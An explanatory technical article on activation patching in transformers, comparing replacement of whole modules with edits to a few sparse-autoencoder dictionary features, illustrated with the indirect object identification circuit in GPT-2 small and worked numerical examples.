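# Editing a few dictionary features versus replacing a whole module in activation patching

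## What are activation patching and dictionary features?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a given behavior. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies some of the internal values from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

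A coarse copy replaces the entire output of one part of the model, while a fine copy changes only a few "dictionary features", which are directions that a separate small network has identified in the model's internal values. Both kinds of edit act on the same vectors inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### Transformers and their activations

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 entries. The text then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Elhage, Nanda and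 colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer *i* is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where *a* is the attention output and *m* the MLP output. The attention output is itself a sum, with one term for each of the layer's attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

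In activation patching, a module is any part of the model whose output an experimenter can replace as a single vector: an attention head, a whole attention or MLP layer, or the residual stream at one layer. A module's activation is the vector it produces at a given position in a given text. Since a head or an MLP adds its output to the residual stream, an experimenter can replace that output and leave the other terms in the sum unchanged. Every later layer then computes from the altered sum.

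### Patching one run into another

Much of the work on patching uses a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), in which GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". The paper named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's parts, made up of 26 attention heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model, attributes the task's popularity to its single-token answer, which is easy to score, and to the experimenter's control over how the template varies.

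Patching needs a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make one by changing a single name. The second "John" becomes "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and now the right answer is "John". The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
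2. Run it on the altered prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but overwrite one module's activation with the stored value and let the rest of the computation proceed.

If the output of the last run moves from "John" towards "Mary", the copied activation contained information that affects the choice of name. The run that supplies the activation is called the donor run, and the run that receives it, whose output the experimenter measures, is called the recipient run.

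Papers use different names for the donor and recipient, so a careless reader can get a result backwards. Zhang and Nanda call the donor run "clean". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call the recipient "clean" and the donor the "patch" input. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call the donor the "target" and the recipient the "base", whereas in *PatchLens* (2026) the target prompt is the recipient. The names vary partly because experimenters patch in both directions. They use the unaltered prompt as the donor to find activations that restore the normal answer, and as the recipient to find activations whose replacement breaks it.

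The choice of prompts also limits what an experiment can detect, because patching only picks up differences between the two runs. It misses anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the text is English or that a name should come next. Changing just the second "John" alters both who the indirect object is and its position in the sentence. Exchanging all the names, to get "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", changes who the indirect object is but keeps it in first place. Heimersheim and Nanda give a table of such variations on the IOI sentence, each of which traces a different property.

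### Measuring the effect

The most common measure on IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has a logit of 12, the difference is 3, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (e³ ≈ 20). Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The 2026 audit reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model, presumably because it counts a prompt as solved only when the right name scores higher than every other token.

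Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the logit difference is close to a natural unit for transformers, because modules add vectors to the residual stream and each addition roughly corresponds to an addition to the logit difference. Probabilities are less suitable because a module that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

To compare prompts and experiments, researchers usually rescale. The recovered fraction is the share of the gap between the recipient and donor runs that an edit closes:

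$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{edited} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference, taken as "Mary" minus "John" in both runs, is 3 in the donor run and −3 in the unedited recipient run, and an edit brings the recipient's to 1.5. The recovered fraction is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A fraction of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the donor's value, though values outside this range can occur. An edit that merely damages the model will also raise the fraction, because the recipient run starts out strongly favoring the wrong name. Heimersheim and Nanda point out this problem for the logit difference in general. In the example, an edit that made the two names' logits equal would give a recovered fraction of 0.5 even if it transferred no information about Mary.

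KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence takes in the whole next-token distribution. For two distributions *P* and *Q* it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

summed over all tokens *t*, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Imagine a vocabulary of two tokens, to which the donor run gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the edited run 0.5 and 0.5. With the donor's distribution first, the divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms); with the edited run's first, it is 0.51. The order matters when comparing papers, because Zhang and Nanda put the clean donor run first and Cunningham and colleagues put the edited run first. KL divergence registers a change that raises "Mary" and "John" together, which the logit difference misses altogether. The price is that it also registers a great deal of variation that has nothing to do with the task.

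### From neurons to dictionary features

Replacing a whole module is a coarse edit. Replacing single neurons, meaning single entries of an activation vector, is a smaller edit, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Copying such a neuron's value from another run may therefore transfer several unrelated things too. In the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior, so nothing in the architecture gives the stream's individual entries a meaning of their own.

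The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. Features that use almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other. If the directions for two features have a cosine of 0.1, a feature of strength 5 produces a false reading of 0.5 along the other. This interference is tolerable only if most features are absent most of the time, which is why Cunningham and colleagues describe sparse activity as a condition for superposition to arise.

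The case against using neurons as units is weaker inside the MLP. Arora and colleagues studied MLP neurons after the nonlinear function and before the matrix that writes back to the residual stream. The nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, which gives some reason to treat individual entries as units. On a subject–verb agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of these neurons were enough to account for nearly all of the behaviour, a circuit about as sparse as those built from dictionary features. Circuits built from the entries of the MLP's output vector were some 100 times larger. Most patching experiments edit the residual stream or module outputs, where some other set of units still seems necessary.

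If each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to learn the stock from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this. It is a small network, trained separately on activations collected from a frozen language model, with an encoder that turns an activation into coefficients and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from them. Cunningham and colleagues use the form

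$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c = \sum_i c_i f_i.$$

Here *x* is the activation and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The rows of the matrix *M* are the features *f*ᵢ, which make up the dictionary. The vector *c* is the code, which gives the amount of each feature in the activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use a common alternative with separate encoder and decoder matrices and an extra bias vector. Dictionary sizes vary widely. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small research model, has 512 dimensions, so a dictionary twice as large has 1,024 features. Marks and colleagues used a dictionary 64 times as large on the same model, with 32,768 features.

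Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|c\|_1.$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a sparsity coefficient α (some papers write λ). Suppose the activation is exactly *s* times one feature of length 1, with *s* positive, and let *c* be that feature's coefficient. The loss is then (*s* − *c*)² + α*c*, and its minimum lies at *c* = *s* − α/2, or at zero when *s* is below α/2. The penalty therefore removes weak features from the code, as intended, but also makes the coefficients of strong features too small. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 SAE studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), mentions this side effect. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every feature vector,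 since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by growing the features and shrinking the coefficients.

Two variants change how the coefficients arise:

- Gated SAEs separate the choice of which features are active from the estimate of how strong each one is.
- TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero.

Sparsity is usually reported as L0, the average number of nonzero coefficients per activation. If three activations use 10, 12 and 14 features, L0 is 12. A larger α lowers L0 but does not set it to a chosen value, whereas a TopK SAE has an L0 of essentially *k*.

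The reconstruction error, *x* − *x̂*, is the part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild, so the activation is exactly the sum of its features and the error. Marks and colleagues put the error at 1–15% of the variance in their SAEs. Such figures can overstate how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in the middle layers of many models a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance, and an SAE that gets that direction right scores well almost regardless of the rest. The paper's SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, with *k* = 64, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share was 12–33%. Changing only the features can miss information that the model keeps in the error.

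Not every feature has a clean meaning. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires only on apostrophes, but another that, according to an automatic description, responds to the number 5 and more weakly to personal names and some nouns. On average, their features were easier to interpret than neurons, as measured by an automated score. Marks and colleagues found the same using human raters.

### Moving everything or moving one thing

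Makelov and colleagues found that many of the locations GPT-2 small uses for IOI encode both the identity of the repeated name and its position in the sentence. Replacing a module there transfers both, along with anything else that differs between the two prompts. A researcher can choose a pair of prompts that holds one of them fixed, but must already have thought of the distinction. A feature edit tries to separate the two within the activation by changing the coefficients for one property and leaving the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged.

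Whether the edit succeeds depends on the dictionary. If the name's position is encoded across thirty features, or partly in the reconstruction error, editing two or three features will not change it. Adding more features to the edit can always change the output eventually, but Makelov and colleagues note that this kind of control is trivial if the edit may replace the entire activation with the donor's. So they compare each edit's effect with that of full replacement, and record how many features the edit changed and how large the change was.

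## What does replacing a whole module show, and what does it mix together?

Whole-module patching is usually done as a sweep. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a 15-token prompt gives 2,160 places where an experimenter could overwrite one head's output. The experimenter runs the donor prompt once and stores all its activations, then runs the recipient prompt once without edits and once more for each place in the sweep. Plotting the recovered fraction for each place shows where copying the donor's activation changes the answer.

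Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the positions will not line up, so Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are each a single token in GPT-2. For attention heads, many experimenters copy the 64 numbers a head computes just before an output matrix expands them to 768. The matrix is the same in both runs, so copying before or after it gives the same result.

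Overwriting any vector may disturb the model, so a change in the output is weak evidence without a control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls. One repeats the patch with a donor prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, which shows how much of the effect doesn't depend on the tokens. The other patches an equal number of random heads from outside the suspected circuit. The paper attributes the effect to the circuit only when the original patch has a larger effect than both controls.

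### Restoring and disrupting

Copying clean values into the altered run (denoising) tests whether a module is sufficient to restore the normal behaviour, and copying altered values into the clean run (noising) tests whether the module is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use these terms, stress that neither result implies the other.

Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. The altered prompt consists of random words. Disrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour, so disruption identifies every part of the circuit. Restoring identifies only the neuron, because the neuron needs both words and restoring the head's output supplies only "Nobel".

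Redundant modules produce the reverse pattern. If two heads can each supply the answer, restoring one of them recovers the answer, but disrupting only one leaves it unchanged.

Restoring the neuron alone works because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring any module also restores what the clean run had computed up to that point, so several modules in a chain can each appear decisive. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives an example from a transformer that classifies sounds. Copying the first MLP's output from a run on a vacuum cleaner recording into a run on a rain recording raised the vacuum cleaner logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction. Copying only the second or only the third MLP's output also changed the prediction.

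### Donor values, zeros and averages

An experimenter can also disrupt a module without a second prompt by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Suppose a head's output is the sum of a constant part, which marks that the head is passing on a name, and a part that depends on the name. Zero replacement removes both parts. Mean replacement keeps the constant part and removes the name-dependent part, while a donor value keeps the constant part and puts in another name.

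Wang and colleagues rejected zero replacement because zero is an arbitrary value, later modules may depend on a head's average output, and the results were noisy. Mean replacement, however, preserves everything that is constant across the reference prompts. An average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

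Heimersheim and Nanda recommend donor values in most situations. A donor prompt lets the experimenter choose which property to vary, and it tends to keep the model's activations closer to those of normal use. Zero replacement is a broader test, since it affects the output if the module matters to the prompt in any way.

Zhang and Nanda tested part of this argument by comparing two ways of altering the prompt: swapping one name for another, and adding Gaussian noise to the name's embedding. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. A swap preserved this pattern with the two names' roles exchanged, but under noise the heads gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a swap but only 0.49 after noise.

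The choice also affected a well-known result about factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. When Zhang and Nanda restored the MLPs, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while swapped names produced a peak two to five times lower. They did not test zero or mean replacement, but they argue that the same worry applies to any edit that feeds a model values unlike those it normally computes. They patched only in the restoring direction.

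### Why replacing a full layer always succeeds

One whole-module patch has a result that is known in advance. As the equations in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) make explicit, the residual stream after one layer is the entire input to the next. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the logits are therefore a function of the *n* stream vectors after layer *i*:

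$$\text{logits} = F_i\big(r^{(i)}_1, \ldots, r^{(i)}_n\big).$$

If the patch replaces all *n* vectors with their donor values, the later layers receive the donor's input and produce exactly the donor's output, so the recovered fraction is 1 and the KL divergence is 0. This holds at every layer, including layers that contribute nothing to the task. Patching before the first layer amounts to giving the model the donor's prompt.

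Replacing the full residual stream therefore sets an upper limit on how closely any smaller edit at the same layer can match the donor's output, though a smaller edit may overshoot the donor's logit difference. It doesn't show which heads, directions or positions matter, because the result would be the same whichever ones did. Replacing the output of a whole attention or MLP layer might not set such a limit, because the recipient's own residual stream is still added to that output.

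The patch becomes informative once the experimenter restricts it to one position. Suppose the two prompts differ only in the second "John". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every activation before the second "John" is identical in the two runs. Before the first layer, replacing the residual stream only at the second "John" has the same effect as replacing it everywhere. After the last layer, replacing it only at the final position has the same effect on the next-word prediction as replacing it everywhere. Somewhere between those layers, the information moves from the second "John" to the final position.

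*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) runs this kind of sweep on IOI in GPT-2 small, over all 12 layers and 15 token positions. It reports the expected route, in which information about the names starts at the names' own tokens and late-layer heads consolidate the answer at the final position.

Replacing the whole stream at a single position can fall well short of the ceiling. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied how Google's Gemma-3-27B prepares a rhyme at the line break before the second line of verse. Replacing the whole stream there, at the best layer, made the model adopt the donor's rhyme about 63% of the time. Replacing five attention heads at the same position achieved about three-quarters of that effect. The 63% estimate comes from five pairs of prompts and has an interval of 48–78%.

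### The circuit for indirect object identification

The IOI circuit shows what detailed whole-module experiments can establish. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small finds all the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They assign this work to 26 heads in seven classes, which is 18% of the model's heads but only 1.1% of its head-position pairs. The table uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

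| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | copy "John" forward by one position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | the second "John" | detect the earlier "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | find the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | the final position | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
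| Name mover | 3 | the final position | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the final position | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the final position | mostly take over if the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later module, whereas path patching changes it only for one chosen receiver and holds the other attention heads at their original values. This separates the head's direct effect from effects that pass through other heads.

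When the logits were the receiver and the donor prompts contained three unrelated names, only a few heads had large effects. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) lowered the logit difference, while replacing 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Using the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, as the next receiver revealed the four S-Inhibition heads. Two more steps led to the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads.

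Patching showed how the heads were connected, but finding out what each head does required other tests. To check that the name movers copy names, for example, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Ordinary patching gives a less complete picture that depends on the prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and restored one head at a time, they used the logit difference to identify three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three name movers with almost every variant of the method. *From Correlation to Cause*, which restored heads at the final position, also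 found the three name movers and a negative effect from head 10.7. It calls 10.7 a backup head, but Wang and colleagues classify that head as a negative name mover.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside it with their mean values. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87% of the performance. But the MLPs kept running during this test, and the model could not do the task when Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first.

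The 87% is also a weaker test of whether the circuit is complete than it seems. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that leaving out heads that work against the right answer can hide the fact that heads that work for it are also missing.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. The larger circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and the simpler one did worse. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps between the larger circuit and the model of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference, and similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit. Part of the difficulty is that some heads are redundant. Knocking out all three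 name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

### Two signals in one head

For example, a whole-module patch of the S-Inhibition heads moves both the identity of the repeated name (the token signal) and where that name first occurred (the position signal). Each signal helps make the name movers attend less to the repeated name.

Wang and colleagues separated the signals by choosing donor prompts that changed them in different combinations. If the recipient is "When Mary and John … John gave", the donor "When John and Mary … John gave" repeats the same name but has its first occurrence in the other position. The donor "Alice and Bob … Bob gave" repeats a different name in the same position. The table gives the recipient's logit difference after the researchers replaced the output of all four heads.

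| Repeated name in the donor | Same place | Other place |
|---|---|---|
| the same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| the recipient's other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these values with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where *p* is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other, and *t* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the recipient's other name. The usual IOI donor, which changes only the second "John" to "Mary", reverses both. In the formula the logit difference then falls by 6.6, of which 4.62, or 70%, comes from position. An experimenter who had used only that donor would see the fall from 3.55 to −3.16 and have no way to divide it.

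Some modules in the circuit mix much less information. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with altered position signals, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as with the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues found that the queries of name mover 10.0 represent the repeated name, the other name and their order.

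Separating signals with donor prompts also requires a prompt for every combination of signals. IOI templates make these prompts easy to find, but if two properties always change together in ordinary text, there may be no suitable prompt for separating them.

Sometimes the extra information in a whole-module patch works against the effect the experimenter wants. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, patched the residual stream of two models answering questions with four lettered options. In one experiment, the altered prompt moved the right answer's text to a different letter. They took the clean prompt's vector at the line break after an option and copied it into the altered prompt at the line break after the option with the same letter, which now had different text. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full copy recovered only 0.18 of the gap in the clean answer's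 logit. Changing the vector along a single direction, which a simple classifier had learned for telling right options from wrong ones, recovered 0.75.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the full vector conflicted with its new context because it also contained information about the old option's text. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite result, with 0.91 for the full copy and 0.38 for the single direction.

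## How is an edit with a few features carried out?

Wong and colleagues moved an activation along one direction that a classifier had learned for their task. In a feature edit, the directions come from an SAE trained on general text, and the difference between the donor's and the recipient's codes determines how far to move along each one. Cunningham and colleagues write the edit as

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j .$$

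Here *x* is the recipient's activation at one token position, and *c*ⱼ is the amount of feature *j* in it. *c̄*ⱼ is the donor's amount of the same feature at the same position, *f*ⱼ is the feature's direction, and *F* is the set of features the experimenter wants to change.

Cunningham and colleagues used the formula on IOI. One of their recipient prompts is "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and the donor prompt has "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". The procedure has four steps:

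1. Choose a layer and run the model on the donor prompt. Encode that layer's residual stream at every token position, and store the codes and the final logits.
2. Run the model on the recipient prompt up to the same layer and encode every position again.
3. At each position, subtract the recipient's coefficient from the donor's for every feature in *F*, multiply the difference by the feature's direction, and add the results to the recipient's activation.
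4. Let the later layers compute from the edited activations, and measure the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the donor's.

An automatic search ranked the features, and the first few made up *F*. This set is the same at every token position, so editing even one feature can change the activation at many tokens.

At any one position, most features are inactive in both runs, so their difference is zero and they contribute nothing to the edit. A feature active only in the recipient disappears, one active only in the donor appears, and one active in both moves to the donor's strength. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M that have 32,768 features and keep 16 at each position. With such an SAE, at most 32 features can differ between two runs at one position, so a feature edit there changes no more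 than 32.

Some experiments edit only some of the prompt's token positions. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to shift Gemma and Llama models from predicting "is" to predicting "are", or the reverse. They left the start-of-text marker and the last prompt token unedited, so any effect on the next word had to reach the final position through later attention heads.

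The SAEs in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) encode activations after subtracting a mean and dividing by a scale. Subtracting one decoded code from another cancels the mean and any decoder bias but not the scale, so the experimenter has to multiply the difference by the scale before adding it to the activation.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two entries and the dictionary has three features, *f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (0, 1) and *f*₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The two runs have these values:

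| | Code | Reconstruction | Error | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | (2, 0, 1) | (2.6, 0.8) | (0.1, −0.1) | (2.7, 0.7) |
| Donor | (0, 3, 1) | (0.6, 3.8) | (−0.1, 0.2) | (0.5, 4.0) |

Let the model's output be the second entry minus the first. It is −2.0 in the recipient run and 3.5 in the donor run, a gap of 5.5.

Editing feature 1 adds (0 − 2) × (1, 0), which takes the activation to (0.7, 0.7) and the output to 0. Also editing feature 2 adds 3 × (0, 1), which takes the activation to (0.7, 3.7) and the output to 3.0.

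| Edit | Activation | Output | Recovered | Length of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.7, 0.7) | −2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Feature 1 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.0 | 36% | 2.0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.7, 3.7) | 3.0 | 91% | 3.6 |
| Whole module | (0.5, 4.0) | 3.5 | 100% | 4.0 |

The last column shows how far the edit moves the activation, which matters for a fair comparison because larger edits tend to have larger effects. Feature 3 has the same coefficient in both runs, so adding it to the edit changes nothing.

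In this example the output is a linear function of the activation, so the effects of the two features add up (feature 2 alone would recover 55%). The later layers of a transformer are not linear, so two features may have a large effect together even if each has little effect alone.

The result also depends on which code the encoder produces, since an activation can have more than one. Because *f*₃ equals 0.6*f*₁ + 0.8*f*₂, the code (2.6, 0.8, 0) gives the recipient the same reconstruction as (2, 0, 1). If the encoder had produced (2.6, 0.8, 0) for the recipient and the same code as before for the donor, editing feature 1 would have recovered 47% instead of 36%. Zhang and colleagues study this in real dictionaries. They refit the coefficients using only features the encoder had already activated, and they require the reconstruction to be at least as good as before. The resulting edits still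 differ from the encoder's in direction and size.

### Why add a difference instead of substituting the reconstruction?

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edit SAE features in image models. They reject the more obvious method of changing the chosen coefficients, decoding the whole code and replacing the activation with the result, because the SAE's errors in every dimension would mix with the intended change.

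In the worked example, substituting the recipient's reconstruction without editing any features moves the activation from (2.7, 0.7) to (2.6, 0.8). This raises the output by 0.2, which "recovers" 4% of the gap. Editing feature 1 then brings the total to 40%, although the feature accounts for only 36%. The additive formula leaves the model unchanged when the set *F* is empty.

The disturbance is much larger in real models. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so a substitution meant to change nothing made the model's predictions much worse. Editing two or three features could easily have a smaller effect than the substitution itself.

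Researchers disagree about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) reports Gurnee's finding that inserting reconstructions raises a model's loss more than random perturbations of the same length do. It also cites two follow-up studies in which the difference disappeared with another kind of random perturbation as the baseline. An additive edit avoids the problem either way because it leaves the recipient's error in the activation.

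One can also account for the disturbance by using the reconstruction in both runs. Delisle and Tan zero a feature and measure its importance as the rise in loss relative to a model that already runs on the unedited reconstruction. They separately report how much inserting the reconstruction degrades the model. This isolates the feature's effect, but in a model that the SAE has already degraded.

The two runs are identical at positions before "Bob" or "Vanessa", so an additive edit also leaves those positions unchanged, whereas substitution would alter them.

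### What remains when every feature has changed

Write the recipient's activation as *x* = *x̂* + *e* and the donor's as *x̄* = *x̂*′ + *e*′, where the first term is the reconstruction and the second the error. If *F* contains the whole dictionary, the sum in the formula is the difference between the two reconstructions:

$$x + (\hat{x}' - \hat{x}) = \hat{x}' + e .$$

The result is the donor's reconstruction plus the recipient's error. It misses the donor's activation by

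$$\bar{x} - (\hat{x}' + e) = e' - e .$$

This difference, *e*′ − *e*, remains even when every feature in the dictionary is edited. In the worked example, it is (−0.2, 0.3) and accounts for 0.5 of the output, which is the 9% of the gap that editing features 1 and 2 did not recover. Cunningham and colleagues' IOI experiments also show a limit on recovery. Their KL divergence levels off above zero, and at a higher value for sparser dictionaries. The limit applies to editing all the features, and an edit to fewer features can still exceed it when measured by logit difference.

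The size of the shortfall depends on how similar the two errors are. If both have length ε and the cosine of the angle between them is *q*, the shortfall has length

$$\|e' - e\| = \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2q} .$$

The two reconstruction errors cancel if they are identical, but leave a gap of 1.41ε if they are unrelated (*q* = 0). Substituting the donor's full reconstruction would miss the donor's activation by ε whatever the value of *q*, so when the whole dictionary is edited, adding the difference gets closer only if *q* is above 0.5. In the worked example it ends up further away, with a gap of 0.36 against 0.22. The additive formula is more useful when only a few features are edited, because the error introduced by substituting a reconstruction could then be as large as the edit itself.

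Some of the error comes from the training penalty, which makes a lone feature's coefficient too small by α/2 and leaves α/2 of its direction in the reconstruction error. If the feature is active in both runs, the two shortfalls cancel and the edit is the right size, but if it is active in only one, the edit is too small by α/2. Ablating the feature likewise leaves α/2 of it in the activation.

### Setting a feature to zero or to its mean

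An experimenter with no donor prompt can replace *c̄*ⱼ with a fixed number. Zero ablation sets it to zero, which adds −*c*ⱼ*f*ⱼ and removes the feature. Cunningham and colleagues found that removing their apostrophe feature mainly lowers the logit of "s", the token that would complete "let's". *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses ablation because ablation has no strength to tune.

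Mean ablation sets the coefficient to its average over some set of texts. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters a good deal for attention heads, but He, Ge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it usually doesn't for dictionary features, because they are sparse and so have averages close to zero. They studied a small transformer trained to play legal moves in the board game Othello. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, with a typical strength of 5, has a mean of 0.005. At a token where it is active, zero ablation subtracts 5 and mean ablation subtracts 4.995.

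He et al. give no measurements for this claim, but *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports some results consistent with it. The paper estimates the effect of ablating a single feature on a single task in about 450 cases for Gemma-2-9B. The effect was negligible in 146 cases when the feature was set to zero and in 142 when it was set to its mean. For Gemma-2-2B, the counts were 55 and 57 out of about 230. The features that mattered may still have differed between the two kinds of ablation.

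Units that are not sparse can behave differently. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units in image classifiers to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero, so those means cannot have been close to zero.

The sparsity argument also assumes an average over varied text. As with attention heads, an average over IOI prompts preserves whatever those prompts share. If a feature that marks the repeated name has a strength between 4 and 6 in every prompt and a mean of 5, mean ablation changes its strength by at most 1.

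Mean ablation also changes positions where the feature is inactive, because it adds the feature's average activation there. Across four models, Guo and colleagues examined 548 combinations of task and feature for which they predicted a non-negligible effect from zero ablation. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the final position. Zeroing such a feature makes no edit at the final position, whereas mean ablation adds a small amount of the feature there.

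Neither ablation can add feature activation that the recipient lacks. In the worked example, zeroing features 1 and 2 recovers only 36%, because feature 2 is already at zero in the recipient and would have to rise to 3. Zeroing feature 3, which the donor edit does not change, shifts the output by −0.2.

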